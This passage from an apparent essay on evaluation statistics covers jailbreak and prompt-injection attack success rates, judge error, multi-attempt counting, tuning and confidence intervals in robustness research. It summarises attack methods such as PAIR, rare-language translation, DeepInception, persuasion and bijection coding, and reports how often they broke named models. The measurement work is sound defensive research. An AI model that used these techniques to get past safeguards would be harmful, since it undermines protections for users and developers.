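and averaging this over goals gives the whole curve up to $k = n$. One success in 200 attempts, for example, counts as a 5% chance of success within ten. The record can't show what would happen beyond 200 attempts without further assumptions.

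Many attackers also learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tests an attack in which a second model revises the request after seeing the target's response. With one prompt template, the attack succeeded on 24% of goals after one round, 47% after two and 69% after three. If the attempts had been independent, the rates after two and three rounds would have been only 42% and 56%. The formula can therefore underestimate the success of adaptive attacks, and evaluators have to run the full sequence of attempts to measure it.

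### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires that each reported rate be a good estimate of its underlying probability.

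To define that probability, they extend the threat model to include a success criterion, a distribution of goals and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. Evaluators must also state how they combine the attempts at each goal into a result.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of mismatched counting is a 2023 paper on generation exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples its answer. The paper reported a success rate of 89% for this method on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG, a method that searches for a string of text to add to the request. But generation exploitation had 392 chances per goal, eight samples under each of 49 settings, while GCG had one final response. Testing more goals or adding a significance test would not have fixed the comparison,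 because the two rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving GCG 392 chances, using the strings it tries during its search.

They then tested whether the sampling settings mattered on their own, using 100 harmful requests, the same 49 settings and 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but success within 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the success rate for many requests but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero for others, and even a small chance of success per response often produces at least one success in 49 attempts.

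An extreme case shows how the average can hide this. Suppose the success rate is 20% with one response per request. If 20% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate is still 20% with 49 responses per request. If every request instead has a 20% chance on each response, the rate rises to almost 100%.

An elaborate attack with many attempts should therefore beat the plain request repeated equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this against a published comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which allowed the jailbreaks about 50 attempts but sampled the plain requests only once. On the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the published success rate was 31% for the plain requests and 88% for the best jailbreak, and most of the 17 jailbreaks scored below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled the plain requests 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The two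 studies used slightly different judges, so the 5-point gap to the best jailbreak isn't reliable, but most of the apparent benefit of jailbreaking clearly could have come from extra attempts.

The 31% is also suspicious because many of the supposedly harmful requests were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case and clearly not in two, and that the other seven were borderline. A model that answers such requests looks unsafe in the table even if it behaves as its developer intended, and more attempts would only raise the measured rate.

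### Errors made by the judge

Judges make mistakes, and repeating the attack doesn't average them out. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The expected measured rate for single attempts is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge labels 76% of successes and 16% of failures as successes for one system, but 90% and 30% for the other. Equal overall accuracy therefore does not show that a judge treats two systems alike.

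If evaluators know both error rates, they can solve the equation for $\alpha$:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For the second system this gives $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30) = 0.50$, the true value. Estimating the error rates requires human-labelled responses for each target and attack, because these rates can depend on both.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. The study ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each, and used three judges. The first accepted any response without a listed refusal phrase, the second was a trained classifier, and the third was the language model Qwen3, instructed to rate how specific and convincing the answer was. The table shows results for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

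| Attack | Keywords (%) | Classifier (%) | Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR (revision by a second model) | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| DeepInception (fictional scenarios) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |

Translation ranks first among the eight attacks under two judges and last under Qwen3. When Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 translation responses the classifier's selection step picked for one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword judge counts these as successes because they contain no refusal. This is good evidence against the keyword judge, but it doesn't show that Qwen3's judgments of the other attacks are correct, since nobody had checked its accuracy on this task.

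False positives also accumulate over attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed responses as successes, and these mistakes are independent, it will report a success for 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts even if none of the responses is harmful. A judge that is accurate on single responses can therefore greatly overestimate success over many attempts.

The same concern applies to an experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 plain requests to Llama 2 100 times. When each request was sent only once, none had succeeded. Within 100 responses, the success rate was 100% as judged by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. A false-positive rate of 0.7% per response would produce the 50% without any real success. However, a manual check found real successes for roughly 42% of the requests, so most of Qwen3's figure is probably genuine. The check was informal and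 relied on one author's judgement.

Tests of prompt injection can sometimes avoid the problem, because a program can check whether the harmful action, such as sending an email, took place.

### A distribution over attack settings

An attack usually has settings of its own, such as a prompt template or a number of rounds, and papers often report only the best combination. Maple and colleagues propose two further figures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure shows how far the best setting is above the average one:

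$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best rate}-\text{mean rate}}{\text{best rate}}$$

It is zero if all settings work equally well and close to one if only a few work. Union Coverage is the share of goals that at least one of the tested settings breaks. It corresponds to the per-image worst case over restarts for image classifiers.

They tested two attacks on 100 harmful requests. One was PAIR with three templates and up to three rounds. The other was bijection learning, which teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code. Its 36 settings combined six levels of encoding with six numbers of teaching examples.

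| Attack and target | Best setting (%) | Mean (%) | VSM | Union Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69 | 39.7 | 0.425 | 88 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75 | 51.6 | 0.312 | 93 |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81 | 15.9 | 0.803 | 100 |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52 | 7.1 | 0.864 | 85 |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 2.7 | 0.842 | 43 |

Someone who saw only the 17% for Llama-3.1-8B would badly underestimate how often an attacker who can try all 36 settings would succeed. Maple and colleagues accept that the best rate is worth reporting, since it shows what the strongest single setting can do, but they object that it leaves out the goals on which only other settings succeed. Calculating the extra figures takes little extra work, because researchers who select a best setting have already run the others.

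The Variant Sensitivity Measure depends heavily on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 bijection settings never succeeded, which pulls the mean down. At the encoding level that worked best, the six settings had success rates between 49% and 81%, and the measure is 0.19 for those six alone, compared with 0.80 for all 36. By the paper's definition, that level leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so nothing is encoded. The best settings for the other two models are also at this level. A researcher could make an attack look more or less consistent by adding or removing settings that nobody would use.

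A different problem with Union Coverage is that it rises with the number of attempts, even if the settings are equivalent. After three rounds on Mistral-7B, PAIR's three templates had succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the goals individually, and on 88% combined. Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates complement each other. But running the best template three times would also have succeeded on more goals than running it once, and without that comparison it is unclear how much the variety of templates added.

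False positives could inflate coverage over 36 settings too. It is somewhat reassuring that the 15 settings that never succeeded on Mistral-7B produced 1,500 responses with no false positives, but the judge may make more mistakes on responses that are closer to a real answer. The evidence also covers only two attacks and small open models, and the PAIR experiments left out parallel searches, which would have added many more settings.

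### What laboratories and official evaluators report

Some developers now publish success rates for several numbers of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a prompt-injection benchmark. The security firm Gray Swan built the benchmark with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of both bodies, describe the public competition it came from. The version in the system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

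Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For the older Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. For most models from other developers, the rate with 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%. Reporting these rates is more useful than reporting a single one, but 15 attempts is still few for an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of people.

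For coding tasks, Anthropic reports both the attack success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts. Gray Swan ran two versions of an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios. The table gives results for models using extended reasoning, without the extra safeguards that detect injected instructions.

| Model | Earlier attacker, per attempt (%) | Scenarios broken | Stronger attacker, per attempt (%) | Scenarios broken |
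|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 31 of 40 | 56.87 | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70 | 31 of 40 | 86.87 | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68 | 27 of 40 | 90.93 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 7 of 40 | 19.47 | 36 of 40 |

The earlier attacker broke over three quarters of the scenarios with a success rate of only 9.26% per attempt. The scenarios clearly differ in difficulty, because nine survived all 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success in every scenario, the probability of a given scenario surviving would be less than one in 100 million.

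A defence can also reduce the two measures by different amounts. With the extra safeguards, the earlier attacker's success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26% to 2.05%, a reduction of more than three quarters, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 31 to 18. An organisation that can block an attacker after a few failures gets most of the benefit of the lower success rate per attempt. The number of broken scenarios matters more for an organisation that can't.

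### Attacker settings and fairness to each target

The number of attempts in an attack is most like the number of epochs in training, because it limits how long the search can continue. Templates, step sizes, stopping rules and the model that writes the attacks are more like the learning rate. The target model's temperature, system instructions and maximum response length also affect the result.

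Nguyen and colleagues showed that the attack budget can decide which of two attacks looks better. On the model Vicuna, DeepInception had one response per goal and succeeded on 32% of goals. A method that repeatedly rewrites the request had five searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When they allowed both methods at most five responses, which limited rewriting to a single search, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. With 50 goals, chance is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The experiment changed both the number of responses and the number of separate searches, so we can't tell which mattered more. The new budgets also differ in computation, because rewriting makes additional calls to a model.

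Using the same attacker settings against every model has the same weakness as using one learning rate for every defence. Attacks developed against one model usually work better on that model than on others. Anthropic notes that models targeted in Gray Swan's competitions tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark for this reason, and leaves them out of its comparison. Excluding them removes one bias, but closely related models may still be at a disadvantage.

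The coding results show how misleading a fixed attacker can be. Opus 5 looks much more robust than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less robust against the stronger one. Gray Swan had trained the earlier attacker on older Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. Anthropic's filters also passed 95% of the requests for Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, because the requests looked like dangerous cybersecurity work. All of the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% figure fairly describes the product as a user would meet it in these tests, but it is weak evidence about the new model's own robustness.

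Both versions of the attacker also trained on the 40 test scenarios. That is reasonable for stress-testing those scenarios, but the absolute success rates can't be applied to attackers who don't know the target's task in advance.

Changes to a benchmark can have a similar effect. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% within 15 attempts, but Anthropic's September figure is 4.8%. The September comparison added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the tests ran with Anthropic's blocking filters on. A reader who compared Fable 5.1's 1.0% with the July figure would conclude that it had halved the risk, while the September figures imply a reduction of almost four fifths.

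To compare how well targets resist a determined attacker, evaluators would have to adapt the attack to each target with the same search budget, just as they would tune each training method with the same budget. A fixed set of attacks is still useful for tracking known threats, but it does not measure robustness to the best possible attack.

### Intervals near 0% and 100%

For the share of goals that an attack breaks, researchers commonly calculate a 95% interval as

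$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share and $n$ the number of goals. The formula works well for middling shares and large samples. If the attack breaks none of the goals, or all of them, the square root is zero and the interval has no width, which would mean perfect certainty after any number of tests.

The trouble is that the formula calculates the standard error from the observed share, which can be zero by luck when the true share isn't. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, instead contains every true share $p$ that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observation:

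$$|\hat p-p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Solving this for $p$, with $z = 1.96$, gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

In Anthropic's browser tests, for example, attackers broke one of 110 scenarios for Fable 5 with the strongest safeguards on. The usual interval for the success rate runs from −0.9% to 2.7%, but a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.0%.

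For Fable 5.1, attackers broke none of the 110 scenarios, and the upper end of the Wilson interval is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, or 3.4%. A one-sided bound is slightly lower. If the true share is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so zero successes in 110 scenarios rule out true shares above about 2.7% with 95% confidence. The results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are therefore compatible with equal robustness. Opus 5's zero successes in 129 browser scenarios, the basis for The Decoder's headline that it "may have solved" the problem, rule out shares above 2.3%.

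These bounds apply to scenarios and attacks like those in the test. Anthropic's red-teamers had developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and no interval covers how well a new attack designed for the newer models and their safeguards would work.

Intervals are also too narrow if evaluators treat attempts on the same scenario as independent. With 200 attempts on each of the 40 coding scenarios and a success rate of 9.26%, the usual standard error over all 8,000 attempts would be 0.32 percentage points. But nine scenarios had no successes. Even if the other 31 were equally difficult, the variation between scenarios would give a standard error of about 0.8 points for a claim about scenarios of this kind in general, and the real figure is probably higher.

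Some widely quoted rates depend on very few scenarios. VentureBeat reported that attackers using up to 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, the Wilson intervals are 52–92% and 33–79%. Comparing the same scenarios with and without safeguards is more precise, but a net difference of three scenarios would still be weak evidence that the safeguards helped.

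In the later test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. Anthropic treats the difference as noise. If both models were equally robust and the attempts independent, seven successes would split at least this unevenly about 45% of the time, which supports Anthropic's view. All five successes against Opus 5 came from a single scenario, which makes the difference even less informative.

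A low success rate per attempt can still leave a large risk over many attempts. The browser test of Fable 5.1 included ten attempts per scenario, or 1,100 in total, and none succeeded. Even if all the attempts were independent, this result would be compatible with a success rate of 0.27% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 42% chance of succeeding at least once.

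## What a robustness paper should report

If a paper already has the usual note about five trials and unchanged learning rates and epochs, it can meet most written rules on experimental statistics by adding a standard deviation. These rules mainly cover how to describe an error bar. They don't specify which methods to repeat, how strong the attack must be or how much to tune each method, and these choices have caused the largest errors in published comparisons.

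### Conference checklists

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, rejects submissions without review if they lack a completed checklist. In item 7 of the NeurIPS (2026) checklist, authors state whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under the guidelines, they should state which source of variation the bars capture, such as the initial weights or the division into training and test data. They should also explain how they calculated the bars, what they assumed about the distribution, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error.

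Much of this is optional. Authors may answer "no" with a short justification, and one of NeurIPS's examples of a good justification is that error bars would take too much computation. A "yes" requires error bars only for the experiments behind the main claims. Item 7 sets no minimum number of runs and doesn't require authors to repeat the baselines, so authors who run their own method five times and each baseline once can answer "yes".

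The checklist covers tuning in even less detail. Item 6 covers hyperparameters and how the authors chose them, and they can truthfully answer "as in the original papers". NeurIPS doesn't ask for the ranges searched or the number of trials each method received. Item 8 covers whether the whole project used more computation than the reported experiments, for example in failed runs. A large figure would suggest a lot of tuning but wouldn't show which method benefited.

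Readers can also learn very little from a "yes". In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) propose an attack on image classifiers and answer "yes" to item 7. They repeated every experiment at least ten times, found standard deviations "typically below 0.05 in absolute accuracy", and left the error bars out of their figures to keep them readable. A deviation of 0.05 is five percentage points if accuracy runs from 0 to 1, but only 0.05 percentage points if accuracy is a percentage. A column of standard deviations with units would have shown which they meant.

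The REFORMS checklist, published in 2024, is for scientists in any field who use machine learning. The *REFORMS checklist template* has 32 questions, and authors must either show where the paper answers each one or justify leaving it out.

There seems to be no broad survey of how many robustness papers follow such rules. The closest evidence is Le and Cao's review of eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which reported a confidence interval. Even if those eleven were a random sample, the result would be compatible with up to 24% of such papers reporting confidence intervals.

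### Official guidance on evaluation

Official guidance in 2026 has concentrated on language models. In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a draft of voluntary practices for comment, announcing it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft treats the number of trials per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

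Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated trials should be a basic requirement. The researchers ran AI agents five times on each task. They note that two agents can have the same average even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. The comment also recommends reporting worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures. Five runs can expose an erratic agent but can't show that an agent is reliable, because one that succeeds all five times could still have a true success rate as low as 55%, by a one-sided 95% confidence bound.

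In February, NIST's *New Report* introduced a distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The distinction applies equally well to image classifiers. Suppose a model always answers the same 100 of 200 questions correctly and the rest incorrectly. Its benchmark accuracy is 50% with no uncertainty, but as an estimate of generalized accuracy, that 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

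NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that separates a system's ability from the difficulty of each question. In its simplest form, such a model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta + b_q$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $\theta$ is the system's ability and $b_q$ is the easiness of question $q$. The approach often gives narrower intervals than simple averages, but it needs more assumptions. It can also separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. On two tasks where language models averaged about 83%, the models were more consistent on individual questions in one task, although that task had larger differences between questions. Robustness researchers could fit the same kind of model to repeated training runs, with images in place of questions. It would show whether a method's failures fall on the same images in every run.

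The most detailed guidance is *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to run several trials per item, report uncertainty, and document how they combine each item's trials. It recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. However, it excludes adversarial testing, so robustness researchers can borrow its advice but can't claim to comply with it.

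The network's position on identical settings is more careful than the usual note in robustness papers. Evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but whether they should use the same prompts and settings for every model depends on the question being studied. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do. A weight decay that suits only one of two defences creates the same problem.

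The network also tells evaluators to tune on separate data and record the settings they discarded. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. At 50% accuracy, a final test on 25 of 100 items has a standard error of 10 percentage points, compared with 5 for all 100. The network therefore calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more. Image researchers mostly avoid this problem because they can take thousands of validation images from the training set.

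### Norms for each kind of claim

What authors should repeat and report depends on what they claim.

| Claim | What to repeat | Score | Uncertainty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training method produces more robust models | Training, for every method compared | Per-image worst case within each run, averaged over runs | All run values and an interval for the difference |
| A released model is robust | Attacks on that model | Per-image worst case for that model | Test-set error |
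| A system withstands repeated attack | Attempts at each goal | Share of goals broken within a stated number of attempts | Interval based on the number of goals |

For a training method, authors should report the score of every run. Five numbers take little space, make a collapsed run obvious and let readers calculate any interval they prefer. They should also give an interval for the difference between methods, because separate error bars are easy to misread. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.23 points, each method's 95% interval is ±0.29 points. These intervals overlap until the means differ by 0.58 points, although a difference of 0.34 is already significant. Standard-error bars stop overlapping at a difference of about 0.21 points, which is not yet significant.

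According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, nearly all the error bars that AI developers publish show standard errors. A bar of one standard error contains the true mean about 68% of the time in large samples, but about 63% of the time with five runs. A 95% interval, labeled as such, is easier to interpret.

The score of a single released model should have a different error bar. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench scored 73.71% on 10,000 images, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.86 points for similar images. The interval doesn't account for stronger attacks, which could only lower the score, so the authors should list the attacks they tried, including any they designed for this defence.

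Authors who compare two released models should also publish a file of the results for each image, so that readers can calculate the paired standard error. For 20 networks and 10,000 images, the file would take up 25 kilobytes at one bit per result.

Attack papers can use the same kind of pairing. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which attacks detectors of faked images, gives a 95% Wilson interval for every success rate and compares attacks with an exact McNemar test. This test uses only the images where two attacks' results differ. Suppose one attack alone succeeds on 30 images and the other alone succeeds on 15. If the attacks were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on any of these 45 images, and a split at least this uneven would occur 3.6% of the time. The test accounts for chance in the choice of images, but not for randomness in the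 attack itself. If an attack has random elements, authors need to rerun it and report the standard deviation between runs separately.

For a system under repeated attack, the main things a paper should add are the counting rule, the number of attempts and the stopping rule. Readers also need to know who or what judged success, how often the judge was wrong, and whether the defender could block an attacker after several failures.

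For every comparison, authors should also report how they tuned the methods, including the range searched for each hyperparameter, the number of trials per method, the data used to choose between settings, and the rule for choosing. The rule should cover checkpoints, since the choice of checkpoint once created an apparent eight-point lead. Where possible, authors should report results under both the original and the tuned settings, because they measure different things.

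### A worked report

Suppose researchers propose a defence called Alder and compare it with an older one, Birch, on CIFAR-10, training each five times and testing perturbations of up to 8/255. All numbers in this example are invented. A weak report would read as follows.

> Alder has a robust accuracy of 55.9%, compared with 53.8% for Birch. Both accuracies are averages over five trials, using the learning rates and epochs from the original papers.

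The attack was 20-step PGD. A reader would conclude that Alder is better by 2.1 points, and a standard deviation of about 0.2 would only make that conclusion look more reliable.

For the full report, the researchers attack every network with AutoAttack and with an attack designed for Alder, and count an image as robust only if every attack fails. They tune both methods with 12 random trials each, with learning rates from 0.03 to 0.3 and weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.002. Batch size stays at 128, and training lasts at most 200 epochs, with early stopping. The researchers choose checkpoints and settings on 5,000 images held out from the training set, using the first two attacks in AutoAttack. They then train each method on five new seeds with its best settings.

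| Method and settings | Robust accuracy in each run (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, original | 51.6, 51.2, 51.9, 51.4, 51.5 | 51.52 | 0.26 |
| Birch, original | 50.7, 51.1, 50.6, 50.9, 50.8 | 50.82 | 0.19 |
| Alder, tuned | 51.9, 51.5, 51.8, 52.1, 51.7 | 51.80 | 0.22 |
| Birch, tuned | 51.8, 51.4, 51.9, 51.5, 51.6 | 51.64 | 0.21 |

With the tuned settings, Alder's lead is 0.16 points. Its standard error is

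$$\sqrt{\frac{0.224^2+0.207^2}{5}} \approx 0.136$$

and Welch's method multiplies this by 2.31 to give a 95% interval of ±0.31 points. This interval applies to the standard test images.

A claim about images of this kind must also include the error from the choice of images. For each image, the researchers take the share of Alder's five networks that classify it correctly under attack and subtract the same share for Birch's five. The standard deviation of these differences, divided by $\sqrt{10{,}000}$, gives the image part of the error. If this part is 0.25 points, the combined standard error is $\sqrt{0.136^2+0.25^2} \approx 0.285$. This slightly overstates the error, because both parts include some of the same randomness from training.

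| Settings | Alder's lead (points) | 95% interval, standard test images | 95% interval, images of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.36 to 1.04 | 0.13 to 1.27 |
| Tuned | 0.16 | −0.15 to 0.47 | −0.40 to 0.72 |

The researchers can now write a more useful conclusion.

> With the published settings, Alder is 0.70 points more robust than Birch. After equal tuning, the lead is 0.16 points, which could be due to chance. On the standard test images, a lead of more than half a point is unlikely.

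The weak attack accounted for 1.40 points of the original 2.1-point lead, and unequal tuning for another 0.54. Someone who uses the published recipes still has a reason to choose Alder, but someone who can tune both methods has little. Finding out whether the remaining 0.16 points are real would take about 30 runs of each method, or 240 GPU-days at four days per run, which few researchers would find worthwhile for so small a difference.

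### The cost of repeated training

The full report needs 44 training runs (20 for the final scores under both settings and 24 for the search), compared with 10 for the weak report. At four GPU-days per run, that is 176 GPU-days instead of 40, before counting the stronger attacks. Requiring this of everyone would exclude many university groups and make experiments on very large networks almost impossible.

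The most useful corrections often take less work than the repeated runs. The researchers could have removed two thirds of the false lead by attacking the ten original networks properly, without training any new ones. Printing all run values, labeling the error bars and disclosing the tuning also take almost no work.

A group that can train a large network only two or three times could train a small one many more times to estimate the standard deviation between runs. If 20 runs of each method on the small network show a standard deviation of about 0.23 points, and the large network varies by the same amount, three runs of each method on the large network give an interval of ±0.37 for the difference. If the group instead estimated the standard deviation from the three large runs of each method, and also got 0.23, the interval would be about ±0.52. But the large network might vary by a different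 amount. In the experiments from Gowal's group, two recipes for networks of the same size had standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.39 points, and at 0.39 the interval would be ±0.62. Runs on the small network also can't show that the ranking of the methods stays the same at larger sizes, so the large runs are still necessary.

Groups could also share baselines. If a group released five trained networks for its defence instead of one, later researchers could test all five with a new attack without retraining anything. Leaderboards could encourage this by accepting several seeds per entry. Tuning results are harder to share because a new dataset or network design may need new settings.

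Authors who can do only one run can make a claim about the trained network and leave open whether the method is better. NeurIPS accepts cost as a reason for having no error bars, but a paper that gives this reason shouldn't describe a half-point lead as an improvement in the training method.

### False precision

Recht (2025), a machine-learning researcher, objects to the growth of the NeurIPS checklist's requirements for statistical reporting. The checklist had one question about error bars in 2021, added statistical significance in 2023 and gained a long paragraph of instructions in 2024, which is almost unchanged in 2026. Recht considers the original question reasonable, because it's useful to know whether a result is stable, but asks who benefits when authors account properly for normal approximations. Recht calls statistics "a bunch of arbitrary rules we use for approval" and argues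 that nobody has shown that these rules improve the papers.

Recht is right that the exact distribution seldom matters much for five similar scores, but a paper should say whether its error bars are standard deviations or standard errors, because readers need to know this to compare a new method with its results. If a table gives ±0.23 over five runs without a label, the standard deviation could be 0.23 or 0.51 points, and the smallest significant difference between two methods could be 0.34 or 0.75 points.

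Recht also argues that a benchmark with only 15 questions needs no statistics, because people can look at the answers, and solving even one hard problem is interesting. That is true for claims that something is possible. One valid adversarial example, for instance, refutes a certificate without any error bar. But a claim that one defence fails less often than another needs statistics, because it depends on the number of failures, which is affected by chance.

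In a later post, Recht (2025) proposes a single mandate, stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. For robustness papers, this would probably help more than further discussion of error bars. Readers who have the trained networks can apply stronger attacks and find errors that a standard deviation would not reveal. But released networks don't show how many settings the authors tried before choosing one, so papers still need to disclose their tuning.

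### Significance tests as a publication filter

If reviewers require a statistically significant improvement, authors have an incentive to keep changing seeds, datasets and baselines until they find one. Published improvements will then be too large on average, even if every calculation is correct. *The easygoing relationship between computer scientists and null hypothesis significance testing* (2022) criticises computer scientists for treating significance tests as the standard way to analyse any data.

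Comparing averages against a fixed threshold also works poorly. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated comparisons in which they knew which algorithm was better. They set the threshold at about two standard deviations, the average size of published improvements. With single runs, this rule accepted about 10% of false improvements and missed about 75% of meaningful ones, where the better algorithm wins at least three quarters of individual comparisons. Averaging over 50 runs with the same threshold reduced false positives to below 5% but missed about 90% of meaningful improvements. Improvements are meaningful from about one standard deviation, so a precise average often places them clearly below the threshold. Their own test, based on how often one algorithm beats the other, had about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements.

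So authors should account for variance, but conferences don't need to make significance a condition of acceptance. An interval from −0.15 to 0.47 is informative because it rules out a large lead in either direction. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook has a category for negative results, although it says to expect a high standard for them. A paper showing that a well-known defence loses its lead after equal tuning would fit this category.

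### Correcting for many comparisons

A paper that compares a new method with five baselines on three datasets makes 15 comparisons. If the new method is no better than any baseline and the tests are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one comparison is significant at the 5% level. Comparisons that share the same runs of the new method aren't independent, so the true chance differs, but it is still above 5%.

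Korgialas and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.030 and 0.040, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050. Only 0.004 is significant. The procedure stops at 0.030 because it is above 0.025, so 0.040 is not significant even though it is below 0.050.

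The correction makes small experiments much less sensitive. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.23 points, a difference must be about 0.60 points to meet the strictest threshold for 15 comparisons, compared with 0.34 without the correction. Authors can avoid most of this loss of sensitivity by choosing one main comparison before they see the results and presenting the others as descriptive.

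Whether a correction is needed also depends on the wording of the claim. "Our method beats at least one of these baselines" needs one, because each extra baseline adds another chance of a false positive. "Our method beats all five baselines" doesn't, if each of the five comparisons is significant at the 5% level, because the claim requires all five results to hold.

The worst case over attacks needs no such correction when the classifier is deterministic. Trying 50 attacks gives an attacker more chances, but every success is a real perturbation within the allowed limit, and anyone can check it.
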